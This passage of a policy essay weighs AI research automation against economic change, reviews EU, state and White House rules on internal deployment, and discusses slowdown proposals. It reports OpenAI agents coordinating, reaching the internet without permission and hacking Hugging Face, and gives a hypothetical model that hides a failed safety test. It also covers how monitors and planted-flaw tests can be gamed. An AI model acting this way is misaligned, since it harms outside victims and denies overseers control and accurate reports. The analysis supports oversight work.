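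When the same people forecast both kinds of event, the gap between them can be very short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That puts the two abilities perhaps a year apart, though firms would still need time to adopt the second.

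Different definitions also widen the gap. Clark's system could be a single secret model that is very expensive to run. The institute's system has to be on sale at a reasonable price and good at every desk job, so a single occupation it can't do well can delay it for years. Most of the panel also has to agree that the system exists, so forecasters are predicting the panel's judgment, which may differ from what has happened. The institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after readers objected to how it had presented a question of this kind.

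Even two medians from one group can point the wrong way. Suppose three people give these dates:

| Forecaster | Automated AI research | Economic transformation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2040 |
| B | 2035 | 2034 |
| C | 2050 | 2045 |
| Median | 2035 | 2040 |

The median date for automated research is five years earlier than the median date for economic change, although two of the three people expect the economy to change first. None of these surveys asked respondents which event they expect first and by how much, so the results don't show the order respondents expect.

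METR came closest in its pilot survey, where it asked superforecasters and experts about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and whether a surge in AI progress would make them more likely. The superforecasters put every event below 0.5%, and the experts put every one above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when METR told them to assume that progress had become three or ten times as fast, but they stayed far apart. The superforecasters evidently think AI research could speed up enormously without much change in the world's energy use. This is only weak support for the view that research changes first, because an economy could double its productivity growth without coming close to doubling its energy use in a year, and because METR considers the results of such a small survey only suggestive.

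In 2023, Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would come before large economic effects. This is still the most direct estimate of which comes first, but it is one person's guess.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Unlike a survey, a scenario has to put events in order. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates much of its coding in 2026. At the start of 2027, its models do research under human direction. By the end of the year, they are superintelligent and direct the research themselves.

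In the story, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for much of 2027 and sells weaker ones. Junior programmers are already struggling to find work, but most of the economy has not been reorganised when a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. Robot factories spread only after that decision. In one ending, the committee chooses to keep racing, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone. In the other, it chooses to slow down, and people keep control. The capability and timing claims are both true in this story, and the lock-in claim is also true in the racing ending.

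Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. They have since moved those dates both later and earlier. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

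The November forecast was a much larger change. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

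So the new dates are only as reliable as METR's estimate. If Anthropic's true figure is closer to the 1.4 that METR got when it included all developers, much of the reason for the revision disappears. Some of Lifland and colleagues' other methods, such as extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research Claude does, also gave dates in late 2027, but those methods rely on Anthropic's own figures.

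The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That assumption is reasonable for estimating what is technically possible. But it excludes the decision that the scenario's outcome depends on, so the dates can't be used to predict whether anyone will make that decision in time.

*AI 2027* has been more accurate about AI companies than about everyone else. MIT Technology Review found it broadly right about AI revenue, data-centre spending, and coding and hacking skills, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory change, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In an August review, the team said their largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure attention showed no rise, though they suspect it was a poor measure. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, which hadn't happened either.

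### A forecast in which the economy leads

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, published in November 2025, has nearly the opposite order. Its author, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, called it "a very central story" of what he expected. In the scenario, companies spend 2026 to 2028 racing to get AI into use. Over the next two years, which he calls "the 1% AI economy", AI starts to become one of the public's top four social issues. From 2030 to 2032, "the 10% AI economy", it is the top issue, unemployment is 7% or 8%, and robots do several basic service jobs. No company builds a superhuman coder until 2032, after which the story splits into a fast and a slow takeoff.

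In this world, voters and legislators would live with a changing economy for several years before AI took over AI research. The companies might still make the last decisions in private, but under laws written by people who had seen what AI could do. Erdil and Barnett expected roughly this order of events in their essay for Epoch AI.

The evidence from 2026 fits this scenario less well than the earlier one. By November AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while unemployment in the United States was 4%. The economy could still change first if AI research stalled on the parts that are hardest to automate. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. If that held AI research back for five years, ordinary firms would have time to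 adopt the models that already exist.

### Who has reason to exaggerate

Clark's employer is selling shares to the public, and a forecast that its product will soon build its own successor makes those shares sound valuable. But the forecast also invites regulation, and Clark calls his view "reluctant", so the commercial motive may not explain much of his forecast. Company staff see unreleased models, but some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that those who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at these companies.

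Academics have incentives too. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lifland and colleagues don't sell AI models, but their reputations depend on a famous scenario, and they call for a pause in the same post that moves their forecast dates earlier. In August, they admitted that they might have chosen their forecasting model's inputs with a subconscious bias towards their existing views.

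Everyone has some reason to lean one way, so past accuracy is a better guide. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

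Some forecasts of AI progress were years too late. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, about 28 years earlier. In late 2025, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI to reach 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that score almost as soon as the survey closed.

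The company leaders look worse in a tally of the loudest predictions, though these are a biased sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five by August, and only one had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Amodei's prediction illustrates Todd's rule, because the share at Anthropic had passed 90% by November 2026, though certainly not everywhere else.

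This record is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 8% and to the medians of 2047 and 2050, which also predate the autumn's mathematical results and METR's study. It is a weaker reason to believe Clark, because most of the successes concern benchmarks, which give AI a clear score, and nobody yet has a record of predicting when a company can do without its researchers.

Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But they also expected much weaker AI than they got. Had they known how good the models would be, many would presumably have predicted larger economic effects and been wrong. Anyone who now infers a quick economic transformation from a forecast of AI's abilities could easily make the same mistake.

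## What laws and agreements reach inside companies

If companies automate most of their research by 2028, they will probably do it largely under existing law. Much of that law borrows from product safety, where a company's duties begin when it puts something on sale. Kwon and Casper argue that this suits AI badly, because a company can give a model its most sensitive work before any customer uses it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026).

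The European Union, California and New York each have rules that may apply during such a period, and six companies have made voluntary promises to the White House.

### The European dispute

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place an AI system on the European market or "put it into service", which includes supplying a system for their own use. Kwon and Casper think this suggests that the Act covers internal use. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, gives two more arguments for this. The Act also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. It might therefore cover a model in California that writes code for a product sold in France.

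Two exceptions limit the law's reach inside companies. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service.

Kwon and Casper consider the exception for scientific research narrow. A model that also drafts contracts for the legal department isn't used only for research. A company has a stronger case for exempting a model it reserves for AI research, so the Act might apply more clearly to an office assistant than to a system that designs its own successor. A regulator could reply that developing a commercial product isn't scientific research. The exception in Article 2(8) looks like less of an obstacle, because it ends when internal use begins if such use counts as putting a system into service.

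The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier companies build. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a model used only in internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. It is debatable whether training next year's product counts as "essential" to it. In May 2026, Pistillo still called it an open question whether internal use is covered.

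Even if the Act applies, the EU would learn little about a model before its release. A Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. Those that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. Until then, according to Kwon and Casper, the main document is the company's safety framework, which describes its general procedures. However, the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and companies must report serious incidents at any point in a model's life. They must also reassess a model whose abilities have changed materially, although they decide which changes are material.

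The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. A fine that large could change a company's behaviour, but lawyers would first have to settle whether the Act applies.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use, which avoids the European dispute. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law also protects certain employees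 who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, is similar. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and makes them register with the state, so officials at least know which companies to watch. But it doesn't protect whistleblowers, and it applies only within New York.

Kwon and Casper find much the same weaknesses in both laws. Neither defines what it means to use a model "extensively" inside a company, so a company could decide that a trial with 200 researchers doesn't qualify. Officials receive summaries of the company's own assessments without the underlying test data, and no independent party has to check those summaries. Neither law specifies which changes to a model require a new summary before the next one is due. A company could let a model start its own training runs in April and not tell the state until June. The company might not report the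 change at all if it saw no added risk of catastrophe.

The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At August's rates, one of OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents would use $1 million of computing in under five months. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the fine.

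California may soon require companies to report how autonomously AI carries out their research. Pistillo and colleagues report that a state agency recommended this in November, and that Anthropic already does it voluntarily. In September, the governor also signed a law on independent organisations that would verify companies' safety practices.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI in general. xAI's commitments now appear under the name of SpaceX. The Accord covers training as well as deployment, so it should apply well before a model's release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

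1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The Accord set no dates for any of this. The companies agreed some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

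| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet and check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

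The last promise is weaker than the others. The White House said only that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any model.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. The Accord could still be useful. If an auditor tells directors that a model is approving changes to its own training code, the directors can order managers to stop it, whereas a state official reading a quarterly summary might never find out. But the directors have a commercial interest in the outcome, and outsiders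 wouldn't know that anyone had warned them.

### Bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give the federal government firmer powers. Neither has become law, and Pistillo and colleagues still treated both as proposals in November. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress.

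The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties would depend on a developer's size. The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. If those standards replaced California's and New York's laws without keeping the quarterly summaries, officials could get better audits but less regular information about internal use.

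The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials would have to deem the system capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. About 1,200 internal agents were each supposed to take a hacking test alone. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information.

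That incident had a victim outside OpenAI who could raise the alarm. If a model quietly spoiled the training of its successor, there would be no outside victim to do so, and the department might have the power to shut the model down without knowing of any reason to.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has a similar problem. It would have officials test for AI that schemes against its developers or escapes their control, and would let them request a company's code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper point out that the government could enforce the bill only once a company released a system externally.

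### One model, released after six months or never

Suppose Northfield, the invented AI company, lets its researchers start using a new model on 1 March 2027 and releases the model six months later. Both state laws apply to Northfield, it has signed the Code of Practice and the Accord, and its quarterly summaries cover calendar quarters.

| Date in 2027 | What happens at Northfield | What outsiders learn |
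|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Researchers begin using the model. | Nothing |
| 31 March | The first quarterly summary is due. | Officials in California and New York receive Northfield's confidential summary of its own risk assessments. |
| 10 May | Staff find that the model hid the result of a failed safety test. | If this counts as a reportable incident, New York knows by 13 May and California by 25 May. The EU's AI Office also gets a report if the AI Act applies. |
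| 30 June | The second summary is due. | The state officials receive an update. |
| 1 September | Northfield releases the model. | The public can read a report on the model, and the AI Office receives a more detailed one. |

So the public learns nothing for six months unless somebody leaks information. By the time the AI Office receives its detailed report, the model may have written much of its successor's code. The auditor and the board committee might know more than any official, but the Accord sets no deadline for them to examine this model.

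If Northfield never releases the model, nothing in the last row happens. State officials keep receiving summaries for as long as the company uses the model, but the AI Office never gets the detailed report, and the public may never learn that the model existed. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has some reason, beyond the commercial ones, to keep its best research model to itself.

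None of these rules clearly requires Northfield to report its managers' decision to let a model approve changes to its own training code, which caused the company's trouble in the original example. That decision would appear in a state summary only if Northfield had assessed it as a catastrophic risk and thought it worth including.

### What companies could report instead

In their September 2026 paper on a possible intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues concluded that mandatory reporting either doesn't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or doesn't specify what companies should measure. Several groups have proposed measurements to fill the gap.

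The longest list is from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They are particularly concerned about an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by giving researchers better tools and more time to check.

They recommend different measurements for companies, governments and outside researchers. Companies could record how researchers spend their time and what AI systems have permission to do. Governments could set up confidential reporting on how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, how companies divide their computing power, and how much of their research spending goes on capital. Outside researchers could estimate some figures from public sources, such as the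 number of researchers at each company. The figures on permissions and high-stakes decisions would be the most useful for working out who is making the decisive choices.

The workshop report by Toner and colleagues, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also calls for better indicators of automation. But its participants could explain away each other's evidence, so more figures of the same kind might not resolve their disagreements. Data on what limits research would be more useful. In the September paper, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Economists could use those figures to improve their estimates of the return to research, which are among the weakest in the growth models.

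Apollo Research's proposed standard deals mainly with whether human checks still work. Pistillo and colleagues want outsiders to see how often deliberately planted flaws, such as a hidden weakness in a code change, get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws. The monitors flag 90, but reviewers wrongly dismiss nine of those and find only one of the ten the monitors missed. Eighteen flaws get through, although the company could truthfully say its monitors catch 90%.

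American regulators already require tests like this in other fields. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray machines, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the regulator knows. Apollo knows the method well because it has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors in a similar way. It might also gain business from a rule requiring such tests. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

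The standard would also measure how long people take to deal with a flagged problem. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and Anthropic's reviewers kept to their usual 50 transcripts a week, the review would take almost two years. A company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but a government could still see a growing backlog as a sign that people were losing track of flagged problems.

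Pistillo and colleagues want each company to list the decisions it will never delegate to AI agents, such as approving a large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents. The company would also disclose any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Testers could check whether people are really deciding by submitting flawed proposals and counting how many the responsible managers reject. Companies would also report how much computing power agents can use on experiments without asking for approval. Pistillo and colleagues propose that a federal standards centre, CAISSI, quickly draw up the first version of these measures.

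### Evaluation before internal use

Reports describe what a company has already done. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider requiring independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies deploy them internally. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are co-authors, so at least some senior people at frontier companies think the idea is worth considering.

In the Northfield example, evaluators would have examined the model before 1 March. They might have discovered ten weeks earlier that it habitually hid failed tests, although models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A two-week evaluation would delay the start of a six-month period of internal use by about 8% of that period.

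Deciding when an evaluation is due is harder. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can change internal models continuously, because no customers depend on a stable version. If Northfield updated its model every week, a two-week evaluation would always describe a version that staff no longer used. Regulators could instead require an evaluation whenever a company gave a model important new permissions, such as permission to start training runs. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors inside the companies, as American bank regulators do with their inspectors. Those auditors could follow changes as they happened, though they might become too friendly with the people they were checking.

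### Secrecy, cost and gaming

Companies can reasonably object that reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic withheld most of METR's strongest evidence for that reason. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment was also supposed to verify how much computing power went to safety, but that part was dropped midway. They conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run.

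Confidential reports to a regulator would answer much of the objection. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest publishing totals for the whole industry, but totals hide little when there are so few companies. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get its two rivals' combined figure. Publishing the least sensitive measurements would be better. A rival learns nothing about how to train a model from the share of planted flaws that reviewers miss, but it could learn a lot from a breakdown of computing by project.

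Governments could also misuse what they learn. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research might let a government hold back every company except one it favoured. This risk is a better reason for limiting who can order a slowdown, and on what grounds, than for withholding information from regulators.

Companies already have some of these measurements, such as how many researchers they employ and how much they spend on computing. Others take far more effort, such as a randomised trial comparing people with and without AI, or a retrospective review of how many errors people missed. Chan and colleagues think the strictest requirements make most sense for companies at the frontier of automated research, which would spare smaller developers most of the expense.

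The objection that companies could game the measures has the least complete answer. Simple measures of quantity are already failing, even when no one is trying to cheat. OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. That comes to about 110,000 eight-hour workdays, enough for one project to dominate any ratio of AI work to human work. Companies could also manipulate better measures. For example, a company could speed up reviews by making its monitors less sensitive, so that reviewers had fewer flags to read.

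Planted flaws would expose that trick, because more of them would get through. Exposing such tricks is the main reason to collect several measurements at once. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in the AI's work, which is more worrying than either change alone. But the tests have to be realistic, because human reviewers and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to make the company look better than it is. The company could also plant flaws that are easy to catch, so an outsider should choose the flaws and decide when to plant them.

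## Where to intervene under each answer

Planted flaws and quarterly reports are most useful if companies are already making choices that will last. If the economy changes first, the same effort might do more good in labour policy, or in helping hospitals and schools use AI well. A government, a foundation or a person choosing a career can't do everything, so each has to decide partly by guessing whether the lasting choices or the economic changes will come first.

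### If companies choose first

If the decisive choices are made before the economy visibly changes, only a few people could affect them in time, because voters and customers can do little about decisions they haven't heard of. A company's directors can order managers to keep a human approval step. Staff can object to removing that step, or warn a regulator after it is removed. Evaluators working inside the company can check whether it follows its own safety rules.

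Governments would have to prepare in advance. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and note that legal safeguards can take years to establish. They suggest emergency plans, war games, and working with data-centre operators on procedures for pausing particular AI research jobs. An official with the legal power to pause a training run would also need to know which data centre is running it and whom to call.

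In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act. He worries that even the policies now gaining support are at least a year behind the technology. If he is right, a legislature that waits to see the effects of automated research before it starts writing a law will probably finish too late. It would do better to pass a law early and let an agency tighten the rules as evidence arrives.

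### If the economy changes first

If the decisive choices come after the economy visibly changes, far more people get a say in them. Workers will have used AI for years, some will have lost jobs to it, and legislators will have real failures to learn from. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is milder if AI's effects appear while companies can still change how they build it.

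Labour policy would then matter a great deal. Amodei suggests wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. He thinks a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

Regulators of particular industries would also have more influence. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he expects AI to swamp that process with new candidates. Agencies could decide now what evidence they would need to accept a computer simulation in place of an animal test. Wider adoption would reveal failures while models are still fairly weak, though it would make people more dependent on AI.

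| Target | If companies choose first | If the economy changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Boards and staff | They can correct a mistake before later models depend on it. | They still help, but customers and voters can also force a correction. |
| Outside evaluators | They are the main source of independent knowledge. | They are one source among many. |
| Government emergency plans | Officials need them before the first emergency. | Officials can improve them after early failures. |
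| Support for workers | It comes after the main choices, though people may still need it. | It affects who gains and who loses. |
| Rules for hospitals, banks and schools | They affect how people use models, but hardly affect how companies build them. | They govern many of AI's most important effects. |

### Measures that help either way

Some measures would be useful whether the decisive choices come before or after the economy visibly changes. Governments could collect better data on AI and jobs, which would help them target support for workers and measure how far the wider economy lags behind the AI companies. They would also benefit from having officials who can test a model themselves, whether the model is designing its successor or approving loans.

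Defences against misuse are another example. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Factories and clinics take years to build, so it makes sense to start early whether the decisive choices come before or after the economy visibly changes.

Liability, which makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness, helps in both cases, but it helps more if the decisive choices come after the economy visibly changes. It works best when a victim can sue. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnosis can do that, but nobody outside a company can sue over a model that quietly spoiled its successor's training.

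### A break-even illustration

Suppose someone has to choose between focusing on companies and focusing on the economy. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each focus if the decisive choices about advanced AI come before the economy visibly changes, and if they come after.

| Focus | Company choices come first | Economic change comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 4 |
| The economy | 2 | 8 |

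If *p* is the probability that company choices come first, the expected values are

companies: 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*

the economy: 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 6*p*

The two targets are equally good when *p* is one third. Above that, companies are the better target, so someone who gives company choices only a 40% chance of coming first should still focus on companies. The threshold is below one half because focusing on the economy when company choices come first loses 8 points (10 − 2), while focusing on companies when the economy changes first loses only 4 (8 − 4). The break-even probability is the smaller loss divided by the sum of both, or 4 ÷ 12.

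The answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the original numbers | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Focusing on companies is worthless if the economy changes first (0 instead of 4) | 50% |
| Companies resist, so focusing on them achieves half as much when their choices come first (5 instead of 10) | 57% |
| Later voters can reverse most company choices, so focusing on the economy is worth 6 instead of 2 when those choices come first | 50% |
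| Disruption to jobs is severe, so focusing on the economy is worth 16 instead of 8 if the economy changes first | 60% |
| Everything is worth five times as much if company choices come first (50 and 10 instead of 10 and 2) | 9% |

The case in which voters can reverse most company choices is the one where the timing claim is true and the lock-in claim is false. The argument for focusing on companies therefore depends on both when they make their choices and how long those choices last. The last row helps explain why people who fear human extinction focus on the companies even if they think the economy will probably change first. They could agree with an economist about every probability and still choose to intervene in a different place.

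A measure worth 7 under either order beats both original options whenever *p* is between one sixth and one half. So measures that help either way look better the less sure someone is about the order. The calculation also treats each focus as all or nothing. In practice, the second hundred evaluators would achieve less than the first hundred, so a government with money for both should usually fund some of each.

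### Choosing a trigger

Many proposals would hold a policy in reserve until a measurable event triggers it. Anthropic's plan for supporting workers, as The Decoder describes it, uses the unemployment rate as the trigger. At around 10%, the government would expand unemployment insurance and help with basic needs. If the rate rose above historic highs, the government would consider new taxes and payments such as a universal basic income. Unemployment is a sensible trigger here because it is the problem the policy addresses.

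National productivity growth would be a poor trigger for controls on automated research. Suppose AI takes over most research at several companies in January 2028, and national productivity starts to rise three years later. Statisticians need a full year of data to tell a lasting change from a good quarter or two, and they publish that data in February 2032. If companies then have six months to comply, the controls begin in August 2032, more than four and a half years after the research changed. A rule based on companies' quarterly reports could take effect in 2028, even with the same six months to comply.

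Public alarm may be no quicker. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to someone at the roadside who sees one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and can tell only that both are extremely fast. AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so they might not notice if it sped up further.

But measures of research speed are imprecise. METR couldn't settle whether Anthropic's pace had doubled, so a law triggered by a doubling would invite years of argument about whether a company had reached it. A threshold based on the computing used to train a model, which Amodei proposed in June for mandatory testing, is easier to check, but it could miss a model that improved through better algorithms.

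Events inside a company make better triggers than measures of the pace of progress, because nobody has to estimate that pace to know that an event has happened. A regulator could require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model, gives its researchers access to one, or grants a model important new permissions. Measures of pace could still prompt modest responses, such as a closer look by evaluators, where a false alarm does little harm.

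### Calls to slow down

The most direct way to give everyone more time is to slow the research. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. By September, 1,386 people had signed.

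The AI workers who signed the statement covered in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The article quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one, with a third party to support it. The statement came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

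About 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed the statement within a day or so, according to a rough count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Those are small shares, but the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained that it played down the danger of extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the wording had to be mild to get so many signatures. The statement is good evidence that well-informed people inside the companies are worried, but it doesn't show that they would support any particular slowdown.

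According to the AI Safety Newsletter, over 50,000 people had endorsed a much more demanding open letter in 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should start slowing down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers.

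Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: giving evaluators the same access as employees, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

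Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added proposals for legislation in November. The most relevant is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

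A 14-day wait delays a company's progress by much less than 14 days, because its researchers keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose about three days' work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the total effect over many models.

| Measure | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
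|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the longer wait is assumed to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because other research continues. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies should stop altogether.

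Slowing research could in principle give firms time to catch up with the best models, so that the economy visibly changes before the decisive choices are made. But firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and all of these delays are shorter than six months. The delays would still be worthwhile, because they would give evaluators time to test a model before it starts work on its successor.

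### Rivals, verification and self-interest

Within the United States, a law could bind every company at once, which would address the usual objection that whoever slows down will lose to someone who doesn't. It would also avoid the risk that competitors break antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to slow down.

China is a harder problem. Anthropic has warned that if American policymakers don't restrict Chinese firms' access to computing, those firms could catch up with or overtake American ones, and authoritarian governments would then shape the rules for AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal.

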